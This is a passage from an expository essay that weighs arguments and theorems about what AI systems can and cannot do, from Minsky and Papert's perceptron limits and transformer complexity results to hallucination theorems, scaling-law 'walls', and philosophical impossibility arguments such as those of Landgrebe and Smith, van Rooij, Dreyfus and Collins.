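Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*. So *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more training cannot help.

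A second layer removes the problem. Unit A outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5. A third unit takes their outputs and fires when A − B > 0.5.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's own theorems were more general. In their perceptrons, a fixed set of detectors, each connected to part of an image, fed the threshold unit. Minsky and Papert proved, for instance, that such a machine can tell whether an image has an odd number of black points only if at least one of its detectors is connected to all the points in the image.

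Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more. But a single unit could be trained with a procedure that was certain to find the right weights if they existed, and nobody had an equivalent for several layers. Their theorem did not cover networks with many layers, but they wrote that in their intuitive judgment the extension to such networks would prove "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

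Backpropagation proved the guess wrong, although a single threshold unit still can't compute XOR. Multilayer threshold networks are hard to train because each unit's output jumps from 0 to 1. A small change to an early weight usually has no effect on the output, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation replaces the jump with a smooth curve and uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986, and XOR was one of the problems on which they tried it. Backpropagation doesn't guarantee the right weights, but it works well enough that developers use it to train LLMs today.

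### Transformers that must answer at once

Almost all LLMs are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer updates the representation of every token at the same time, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other tokens. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer text gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers. The fixed number of layers is a handicap in tasks where each step needs the result of the one before, such as evaluating an expression with deeply nested brackets.

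*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this handicap precise by proving that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by a certain kind of circuit with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A circuit here is a loop-free network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold, much like Minsky and Papert's unit.

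XOR is in TC⁰, since two layers suffice. Solving linear equations probably is not. A computer can solve them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input length. Linear equations are among the hardest problems of that kind, so they lie outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ contains every problem that can be solved in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this research, lists whether it does as an open question. Hardly any specialist expects it to. The claim that transformers cannot solve linear equations in one pass therefore depends on an unproved conjecture, unlike the result about XOR.

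The theorem also assumes that every number inside the network has limited precision, with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Earlier work that allowed infinite precision concluded that transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that their assumption is more realistic, because practical models store each number in 16 or 32 bits. They also point out that the limits apply to exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may handle short ones easily. The theorem does not cover models that read their own earlier output before producing more, which is how chatbots write answers.

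### What chain of thought adds

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with and without chain of thought on evaluating expressions such as (2 + 3) × 4. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number, so only a few results are possible. Modulo 7, the answer is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Feng and colleagues assume that TC⁰ is smaller than a slightly larger class called NC¹, which specialists believe but have not proved. Under this assumption, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial rate at which the network widens with the length of the expression, there is some length at which no such transformer can correctly evaluate all expressions if it has to answer at once. Ordinary scaling does not remove this limit, so it is a limit of an approach in the full sense, provided that the approach excludes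 chain of thought.

With chain of thought, a transformer with five layers and constant width can solve the task at any length. It performs one operation per line and copies the rest, first writing 5 × 4 and then 6. Since each line becomes input for the next, the effective depth grows with the length of the written solution. Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task and three others. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60 per cent, while those trained on worked solutions mastered the tasks and could handle longer inputs than those in their training data.

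How much chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the relationship for an input of length *n* in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Kolaitis and Sengupta gave the result for unlimited length.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more: only problems that need very little memory |
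| About *n* | Everything a Turing machine can do in about *n* steps, and nothing that needs much more than *n*² |
| Some power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. The transformer uses its chain of thought as the machine's memory. For each step of the machine, it writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current square, the transformer adds up all past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote.

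The last row implies that if a task is computable, some transformer with unlimited chain of thought can do it. A proof that no such transformer could do a task would therefore also prove that no computer could.

The results show that a transformer with suitable weights exists, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this does not imply that a model can learn those weights. Multilayer networks were in much the same position in 1969, when people knew what the networks could compute but not how to train them. The construction also uses slightly non-standard versions of attention and of the step that rescales numbers between layers. Real models can read only a limited amount of text, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps will often cost too much. Any of these may still impose a practical limit, but the theorem about one pass doesn't establish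 it.

In the 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that any network that runs in parallel as easily as a transformer will have similar limits. If so, replacing the transformer with another highly parallel design would not help. Developers want parallel designs because those are the ones they can train at massive scale. Chain of thought avoids this dilemma in part by giving up parallelism when the model answers, since the model has to produce each token before it can start the next.

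### A limit on computation per answer

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) claims a much lower ceiling, based on the number of operations an LLM performs. For a prompt of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, attention takes roughly *N*² × *d* operations, whatever the prompt is about. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model that always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an algebra problem. They argue that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more steps than the model performs. They cite the time hierarchy theorem, a classic result that computers can solve more problems when given more time, and conclude that LLMs and the agents built on them will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that take *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*. To hallucinate is to produce a false statement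 that sounds plausible, though Sikka and Sikka also count answers that are right by accident.

The principle is sound, but the count covers only the operations for one token, and an LLM performs a new round of operations for every token it writes. One of the paper's examples is listing all strings of length *k* made from two symbols. There are 2ᵏ of them, so a complete answer has at least that many tokens, and the model's total computation grows with it. The paper also applies the limit to calculating how many strings there are, but that takes only a few multiplications.

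Their other examples have similar problems. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. But the two matrices together contain 2*n*² numbers, so if the prompt includes them, *N* is at least 2*n*² and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³. For the travelling salesperson problem, they say that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others, which is true of the crudest method. But a standard exact method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, takes on the order of *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities. The small Llama model performed more operations than that on its 17-token prompt.

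A model with enough operations for a task may still be unable to use them for it, and the circuit results are more informative on this point. Feng and colleagues stress that the obstacle in their arithmetic task is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, not the total amount of computation.

Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe reasoning models escape this limit. Their first reason is that each step of a reasoning model still has the same limit. But many limited steps can add up to an unlimited computation, as the imitation of a Turing machine shows. Their second reason is that the budget of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. That may be correct for a given model and task, but developers can raise the budget.

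Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to the bare model and leave open what a system with added parts can do. The paper, which Futurism notes has not been peer reviewed, says that several LLMs working together can "obviously" do more than one. Vishal Sikka, its elder co-author and a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told Wired in remarks quoted by Futurism that a "pure LLM" has the limit, but that people can build components around LLMs that overcome it. For example, an LLM that hands matrices to an ordinary program needs to do very little of the multiplication itself.

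### Must every model give false answers?

Two well-known papers ask whether hallucination is inevitable. They reach different answers, largely because they define the problem differently.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines an idealised world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and some computer program could produce all the answers. A model can train on any number of questions paired with their correct answers. It hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong no matter how much it trains.

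The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, by which he showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one column and all the questions in a row, and fill in each model's answers. Then choose *f* so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from what model 0 gives, the correct answer to question 1 differs from what model 1 gives, and so on down the diagonal. With invented answers, the table might begin like this:

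| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer (*f*) | no | yes | no |

Every model gets at least one answer wrong. Training on more examples doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues list each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and each of those also gets at least one answer wrong. With a small change to the construction, every model on the list gets infinitely many questions wrong.

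This proof does cover every computer program that always finishes with an answer, and it uses no fact about neural networks, text or scale. Xu and colleagues present its independence of architecture as a strength, and mathematically it is. But it means the theorem would also apply to any successor of LLMs that learns from examples on a digital computer, and to people if their answers are computable. The theorem therefore can't show that LLMs are worse than some other design.

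The theorem also does not identify a task that machines cannot do. The function *f* is computable, so some program gets every answer right. The theorem rules out a single learner that could learn every computable function from examples, a kind of result that goes back to Mark Gold's work in the 1960s. A learner without that ability can still correctly answer every question that people want answered.

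Xu and colleagues argue that since their formal world is part of the real one, hallucination is inevitable in the real world too. This is the weakest step in the paper. They built *f* to contradict the models, and nobody has reason to ask a chatbot about it. Even infinitely many wrong answers may do no harm, because people will only ask a finite number of questions, and the model could get all of those right. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a later paper, takes the position in its title.

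Xu and colleagues exclude from their proof systems that receive information about *f* from a source other than training examples, such as a database, a search engine or rules that people have programmed. They consider supplying such information a promising remedy, although they do not know how well it scales. Their proof also covers a group of models working together, which they treat as one larger model.

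Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more practical explanation, based on how developers train and grade models. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Such a fact follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never cannot work it out from other facts. But the model has learned what dissertation titles look like and can easily produce one. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objective would lead to errors even if every text in the training data were true, and they relate the error rate to the share of such facts that appear only once in that data. Their analysis doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so changing the architecture alone would not remove the problem.

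They also blame the way tests are scored. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model should always guess. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses a point. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent sure.

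Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Futurism reports that they expect accuracy never to reach 100 per cent, but say that models "can abstain when uncertain". These claims are consistent, since a model that answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and declines the other 30 has an accuracy of 70 per cent and has said nothing false. Xu and colleagues accept that a model may refuse any number of questions, but reply that a useful one must eventually answer something outside its training data, and that their proof then applies to that answer. This is correct, but only for a function chosen to contradict the model.

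Such theories also have to define a false statement, and their definitions can be odd. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could have produced. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if that statement is a genuine discovery.

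### A wall inferred from measurements

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue from measured trends that making LLMs reliable enough for science by scaling would be "intractable by any reasonable measure". They do not prove that LLMs cannot become reliable.

The trends are known as scaling laws. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text with a number called the loss, and they have found that it falls smoothly as they add resources:

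*L* = *A* / *N*^α

*L* is the loss, *N* is the amount of data, parameters or computation, and *A* and the exponent α are constants fitted to the measurements. To divide the loss by *k*, a developer has to multiply *N* by *k*^(1/α). When α is 0.1, 1/α is 10, so cutting the loss tenfold requires multiplying *N* by 10¹⁰, or 10 billion.

| Exponent α | Resources needed to halve the loss | Resources needed to cut it tenfold |
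|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, put the scaling exponents of current LLMs between 0.05 and 0.1. They concede that there is no wall in the strict sense, where more data would make the models worse. They use "wall" to mean the point at which further improvement requires more money and energy than anyone can supply.

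The resources needed depend heavily on the exponent. The simple formula assumes that the loss can fall to zero, but no model can predict text perfectly, because a sentence can often continue in several ways. Adding a constant for this unavoidable loss makes the fitted exponents much larger. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) cites published values of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and a reanalysis that gives 0.35 and 0.37. These are close to the exponent in the last row of the table, where a tenfold cut takes a thousand times the resource.

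Succi and colleagues reply that the constant makes no practical difference, because the total loss still falls slowly once the unavoidable part dominates. Their mathematics is right. The effective exponent is the fitted exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that scaling can still remove. If that share is a quarter, an exponent of 1/3 becomes 1/12, or about 0.08, which is within their range. But even a perfect model would have the unavoidable loss, so that loss does not measure the model's errors. The part that scaling can remove still shrinks at the faster rate.

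Succi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for small exponents, based on work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. It assumes that the variation in the data takes *d* independent numbers to describe, and that a model approximates the right answer by dividing this *d*-dimensional space into *N* small cells. Halving the width of each cell takes 2ᵈ times as many cells. For a smooth function and a reasonably good approximation within each cell, the squared error falls with the fourth power of the width, which gives an exponent of about 4/*d*. If *d* is 100, as they suggest for language models, the exponent is 0.04. They conclude that any data with *d* above 40 limits the approach to an exponent below 0.1. But they also describe 4/*d* as a lower bound, so the actual exponent could be larger.

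Even if the loss does fall as slowly as claimed, the reliability of a whole system can improve much faster. The million-move Tower of Hanoi system, for example, did not need a model with a tiny loss. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 1 per cent of the time. If it answers three times and its errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, so tripling the computation cuts errors about 33-fold. Independence is a strong assumption, since a model often repeats the same mistake, but checking answers with a calculator or a database can help even when errors are not independent.

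Coveney and Succi's argument therefore applies to LLMs improved mainly by scaling up pretraining. Coveney and Succi say the decline they foresee need not occur in all future AI research, and they recommend methods that rely more on understanding the structure of a problem.

A measured trend, unlike a theorem, can also change. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that an apparent limit on improvement is specific to a task, a resource and a range of budgets, and describes experiments that could reveal the cause. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the slowdown was temporary. If a model with a different structure improves faster on the same data, the first model's structure was probably limiting it. If several well-chosen designs all level off at the same loss over a long enough range, the likely cause is noise in the data or a badly specified task, and changing the design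 will not help.

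## Arguments that no machine could ever do it

Showing that AI will never have a capability takes an argument that covers every possible machine, and few critics of AI offer one. The most ambitious recent attempt is *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who first made the argument in a 2022 book.

### An argument from complex systems

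Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, however fast computers become. The argument needs four premises:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Computers only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
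4. A machine could match human intelligence only by executing an adequate model of the system that produces it.

The fourth premise is mostly implicit. They say that no amount of computation will reproduce a system's behaviour without an adequate model, and they assume that matching human intelligence means reproducing human behaviour.

The first premise is hard to dispute. They define a complex system, roughly, as one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states.

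The second premise depends on what counts as an adequate model. Landgrebe and Smith apply the term "complex system" to all organisms and all of inanimate nature, which includes the atmosphere. Weather forecasters model the atmosphere well enough to make useful forecasts several days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count LLMs among them. So even if complete models are impossible, a partial one might be good enough for a given capability.

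### The gamble

Landgrebe and Smith use ergodicity to support the second premise. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability.

The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent. For players who start with $100, the first two rounds look like this:

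| First round | Second round | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | $225 |
| Win | Loss | $90 |
| Loss | Win | $90 |
| Loss | Loss | $36 |

The average is $110.25, although three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, but the median player has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold almost all the money.

AI developers train a model on past examples. The standard guarantees about its performance assume that later examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same range of cases with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic world they never do, so a low error on the training examples doesn't guarantee good performance on later ones. They are right about the guarantees, but a model can succeed without them if the new cases have enough in common with the old ones.

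The gamble is also a poor example of something computers can't handle, since a few lines of code can simulate it. A player can do well without predicting any round by staking only a quarter of their wealth each time, a rule a computer can follow as easily as a person can. Each round then multiplies the player's wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and √(1.125 × 0.9) is about 1.006, so the typical player now gains about 0.6 per cent a round.

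Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. But the gamble is non-ergodic and still easy to model, so non-ergodicity alone does not establish the second premise. They also need the claim that real life has too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from.

### Does the argument rule out people too?

That further claim would be a problem for people too. A child also learns from a limited past and then has to act in a future that differs from it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But if so, at least one physical system copes with an open-ended world without anyone having built a mathematical model of that world for it. They have to explain why an artificial learner could not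 do the same.

Their explanation is the third premise, that computers only execute models. This is true in the sense that engineers have to specify the learning procedure, but they don't have to specify what the system will know afterwards. The developers of LLMs, for example, don't write in the rules of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as a huge implicit model. They doubt that any such model can capture a complex system as a whole, but a human brain doesn't capture the whole of its surroundings either.

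The fourth premise, that intelligence requires the whole system, is the weakest. The evidence for it is that neurological disease and intoxication impair people even when they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. This shows how much human brains depend on their parts, but another kind of system may not have those parts. A stroke can destroy someone's ability to calculate, yet a pocket calculator adds correctly without modelling any brain. One possible reply is that arithmetic, unlike conversation, is a closed task with fixed rules. That may be so, but then each open-ended ability needs a separate argument, and the general argument about modelling brains is no longer enough.

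### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections. One is based on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989 and other mathematicians extended. According to the theorem, a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The objection is that if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

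They reply that the theorem does not show that training would find this network, that it covers only a fixed function on a bounded range, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a fixed function. The reply about training is correct, and Merrill and Sabharwal make the same point about transformers. The reply about fixed functions is less convincing. A function can take a person's whole history as input and give a probability for each possible answer, so it can represent someone who answers the same question differently on different days. An LLM with fixed parameters already answers the same question differently depending on the conversation so far. The history grows without limit, so the theorem does not cover it, but computers can process inputs of any length if they have enough memory.

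The other objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what people now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. In his version it has to be a quantum computer. If the brain is such a system, a computer can simulate it and so do whatever it does. Landgrebe and Smith give three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
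- The simulation would need the right equations and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with their environment, and nobody can obtain these.
- Even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only a single path of a non-ergodic process, and would not predict an open environment.

The reply about the starting state is strong against anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle, but it concerns what people can find out. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. They describe the models as unobtainable "in practice", which is a weaker claim than mathematical impossibility.

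They concede too much in their reply about the single path. Every living person's brain follows a single path. A machine that did the same, connected to its surroundings by cameras and microphones, could hold conversations and learn new jobs. It would be AGI whether or not it could predict the world.

### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also respond to rising test scores, arguing that the scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. A solution counts as right if it passes the project's own tests. Leading models reached nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests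 that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

Memorisation inflates the scores, and faulty tests lower them. The 59.4 per cent figure covers only problems that the model often failed, so faulty tests caused part of what looked like a limit of the model.

Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-bench Pro, which they say uses private code to limit memorisation. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, against more than 70 per cent for comparable models on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer test's problems are longer and harder. But eight months later OpenAI reported a score of 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, and in July 2026 it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

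If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, 70 per cent are sound. Even if every broken task counted as a success, at least 50.3 of the 80.3 points came from sound tasks, so at least about 72 per cent of the sound tasks succeeded. Broken tasks therefore cannot explain the rise from 23 per cent, though memorisation might explain some of it.

Landgrebe and Smith admit that none of this supports their thesis directly. They write that the failures of benchmarks are particular while their claim is about all machines, and that a faulty test does not show that the capability is absent. They also accept that models keep improving on tests that resist memorisation, though more modestly. Still, they predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training data, and they think Apple's puzzle study already makes this obvious. That study is a strange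 choice of evidence, since its most robust failure was on the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is surely in the training data.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that the mind may be a kind of computation. But they claim to prove that nobody can build a mind by training a machine on data in a realistic amount of time.

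They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. Her data are free of errors, and she may use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She looks for a program no longer than some limit *K*. A program of this kind certainly exists, and the standard it has to meet is very low:

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

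Here *s* is a random situation that takes *n* binary digits to describe, and *A*(*s*) is what the program does in it. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in that situation. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

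Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It says that no method can do this in polynomial time, so the resources needed grow astronomically with *n*. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that pair a string of binary digits *x* with a single digit *y*. Either some short program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, assuming, as nearly all specialists do, that a large class of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution.
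2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it these examples, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole procedure several times.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect one must exist, and otherwise there is none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

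Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, disputes the second step. The method was supposed to learn human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules of chess. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, so they may lack this structure, and a method that learns human behaviour may fail on them.

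He shows what goes wrong by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a computer cannot learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

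Guerzhoy accepts the proof if the theorem is about a method that works on every source of examples, as stated in the paper's appendix. But on that reading, the theorem shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Like the theorem that every model must hallucinate, it rules out a universal learner, which isn't needed to imitate people.

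Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because, they say, they gave Dr. Ingenia every advantage. They did make her task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by letting the examples come from anywhere.

Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the argument. People can carry out algorithms, including ones for encryption, so perhaps some human behaviour is unlearnable. But people mostly carry out such algorithms with pen and paper, and if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner can predict the encrypted message, but neither could another person without the key.

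Guerzhoy also points out that every practical learning method has inductive biases: it finds some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition networks work partly because their design suits natural images, and a child presumably starts with biases that suit human life. A proof that machines can't learn human behaviour would have to show that no machine can have suitable biases, and nobody has shown this. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

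Even if the theorem were repaired, its conclusion would be limited. Van Rooij and colleagues mostly argue against AGI in the next few decades, and they grant that human-like AI is possible in principle. Their theorem is also about behaving like a person, which many capabilities do not require. For example, Stockfish plays chess too well to pass as a human player.

### Bodies and communities

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, started from what skilled people do. His argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books was roughly this:

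1. Everyday competence is mostly knowing how to act. A good driver sees what the situation calls for without comparing alternatives.
2. This ability depends on a background of bodily habits, needs and culture that nobody can fully write down as facts and rules.
3. Computers work by applying formal rules to explicit symbols.

The first two premises have held up well. The AI of his time consisted largely of hand-written symbols and rules, and it ran into roughly the problems he expected. The third premise does not establish that no machine could ever do it. A computer that runs a neural network also follows formal rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and the network learns from examples how to recognise a face.

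Dreyfus came to see the result as the defeat of one research programme. "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up," he said in 2007. He still thought that a machine with human intelligence would need something very like a human body, with its needs and pleasures. That requirement is demanding, but a robot might meet it. LLMs also seem to have picked up a good deal of the human background from text alone, which suggests that he may have overestimated how much of it requires a body.

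Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, makes a similar case about scientific discovery. Collins is a sociologist of science, and his essay appeared in 2026, days after OpenAI reported that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where people already agree on the objects and the rules. He counts chess, mathematical problems and protein folding among these. The rest of science is different, he argues:

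1. At the frontier, scientists have to decide what to look for and what counts as data or as a result.
2. They settle such questions as a community, with a language of its own that they keep extending.
3. Only someone immersed in the community can take part.
4. AI systems are not immersed in it.

He has a good example for the first premise. BACON, a 1980s program that was said to have rediscovered Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, worked on figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to find the pattern in raw observations.

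The second and third premises are also plausible, at least if a finding counts as a discovery only after other scientists have accepted it. But an outsider may still find something that they later accept.

The fourth premise describes how people use AI now. A laboratory could let a system follow its meetings, experiments and quarrels for years. Collins compares a person who joins a group to a thermometer, which takes on the temperature of its surroundings, and the comparison does not depend on the newcomer being human. He asks whether people can build machines that mimic human beings so well that nobody can tell the difference, and answers "Not yet". The magazine's introduction to the essay uses the word "never", but only about AI that has no involvement with working scientists.

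Collins also says that LLMs look like members of a language-speaking group unless one examines them very carefully. Landgrebe and Smith had argued that dialogue was one of the abilities AI models could not emulate.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's appeal to the human brain, which many others share, is an existence proof: it points to a known case showing that a thing can happen. The reasoning has three premises:

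1. People have the capability.
2. Physical processes in the brain, the body and their surroundings are enough to produce it.
3. An artificial system could carry out those processes, or others with the same result.

The first premise limits the proof to things people can do. People can't forecast share prices ten years ahead, so the brain is no evidence that a machine could.

The second rules out a non-physical mind. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and describe their position as strict materialism. Collins believes that intelligence belongs more to human groups than to single brains, but groups are also physical, so his view implies only that a machine might need to be part of a group to be intelligent.

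The third premise has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that an ordinary digital computer could do the job. Fox gives the usual reasons. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a classical computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time and memory. The first claim is a well-supported hypothesis that future physics might overturn.

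The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue on mathematical grounds that no machine could fully match the human mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) sets out their argument. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic has some true statement that it cannot prove. Lucas argued in 1961 that every machine is such a system, but that people can see that the unproved statement is true. But people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician.

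The weaker version requires only that people could build some artificial system with the capability. It might be a device unlike a present-day computer, or even an organ that biologists grow from cells. Lucas's argument doesn't apply to a grown brain, and neither does Landgrebe and Smith's, because the brain would not be executing a mathematical model. Some people would not call it AI. But brains form naturally during pregnancy, and it is hard to think of a reason why people could never, even in principle, build one artificially.

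The existence proof therefore makes it very likely that some artificial system could do any given task that people can do. It is a much weaker argument against claims that no machine ever will in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

Simulating a brain could take an enormous amount of computing power. The direct method of simulating *n* interacting quantum particles exactly on a classical computer, when each particle has two possible states, needs 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thought depended on the exact quantum state of the brain, a classical simulation would be possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Simulating only the neurons would take far less computing power, but it means assuming that the finer details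 do not matter.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence can run on little power, at least in living tissue. But evolution took more than 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to human beings. Engineers can plan ahead and copy what works, which might make them far quicker, but they might also miss something that evolution found by luck. The brain does not show when they will succeed, just as the sun shows that fusion is possible but not when anyone will build a fusion power station.

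## Cold fusion, fusion power and what a failed route shows

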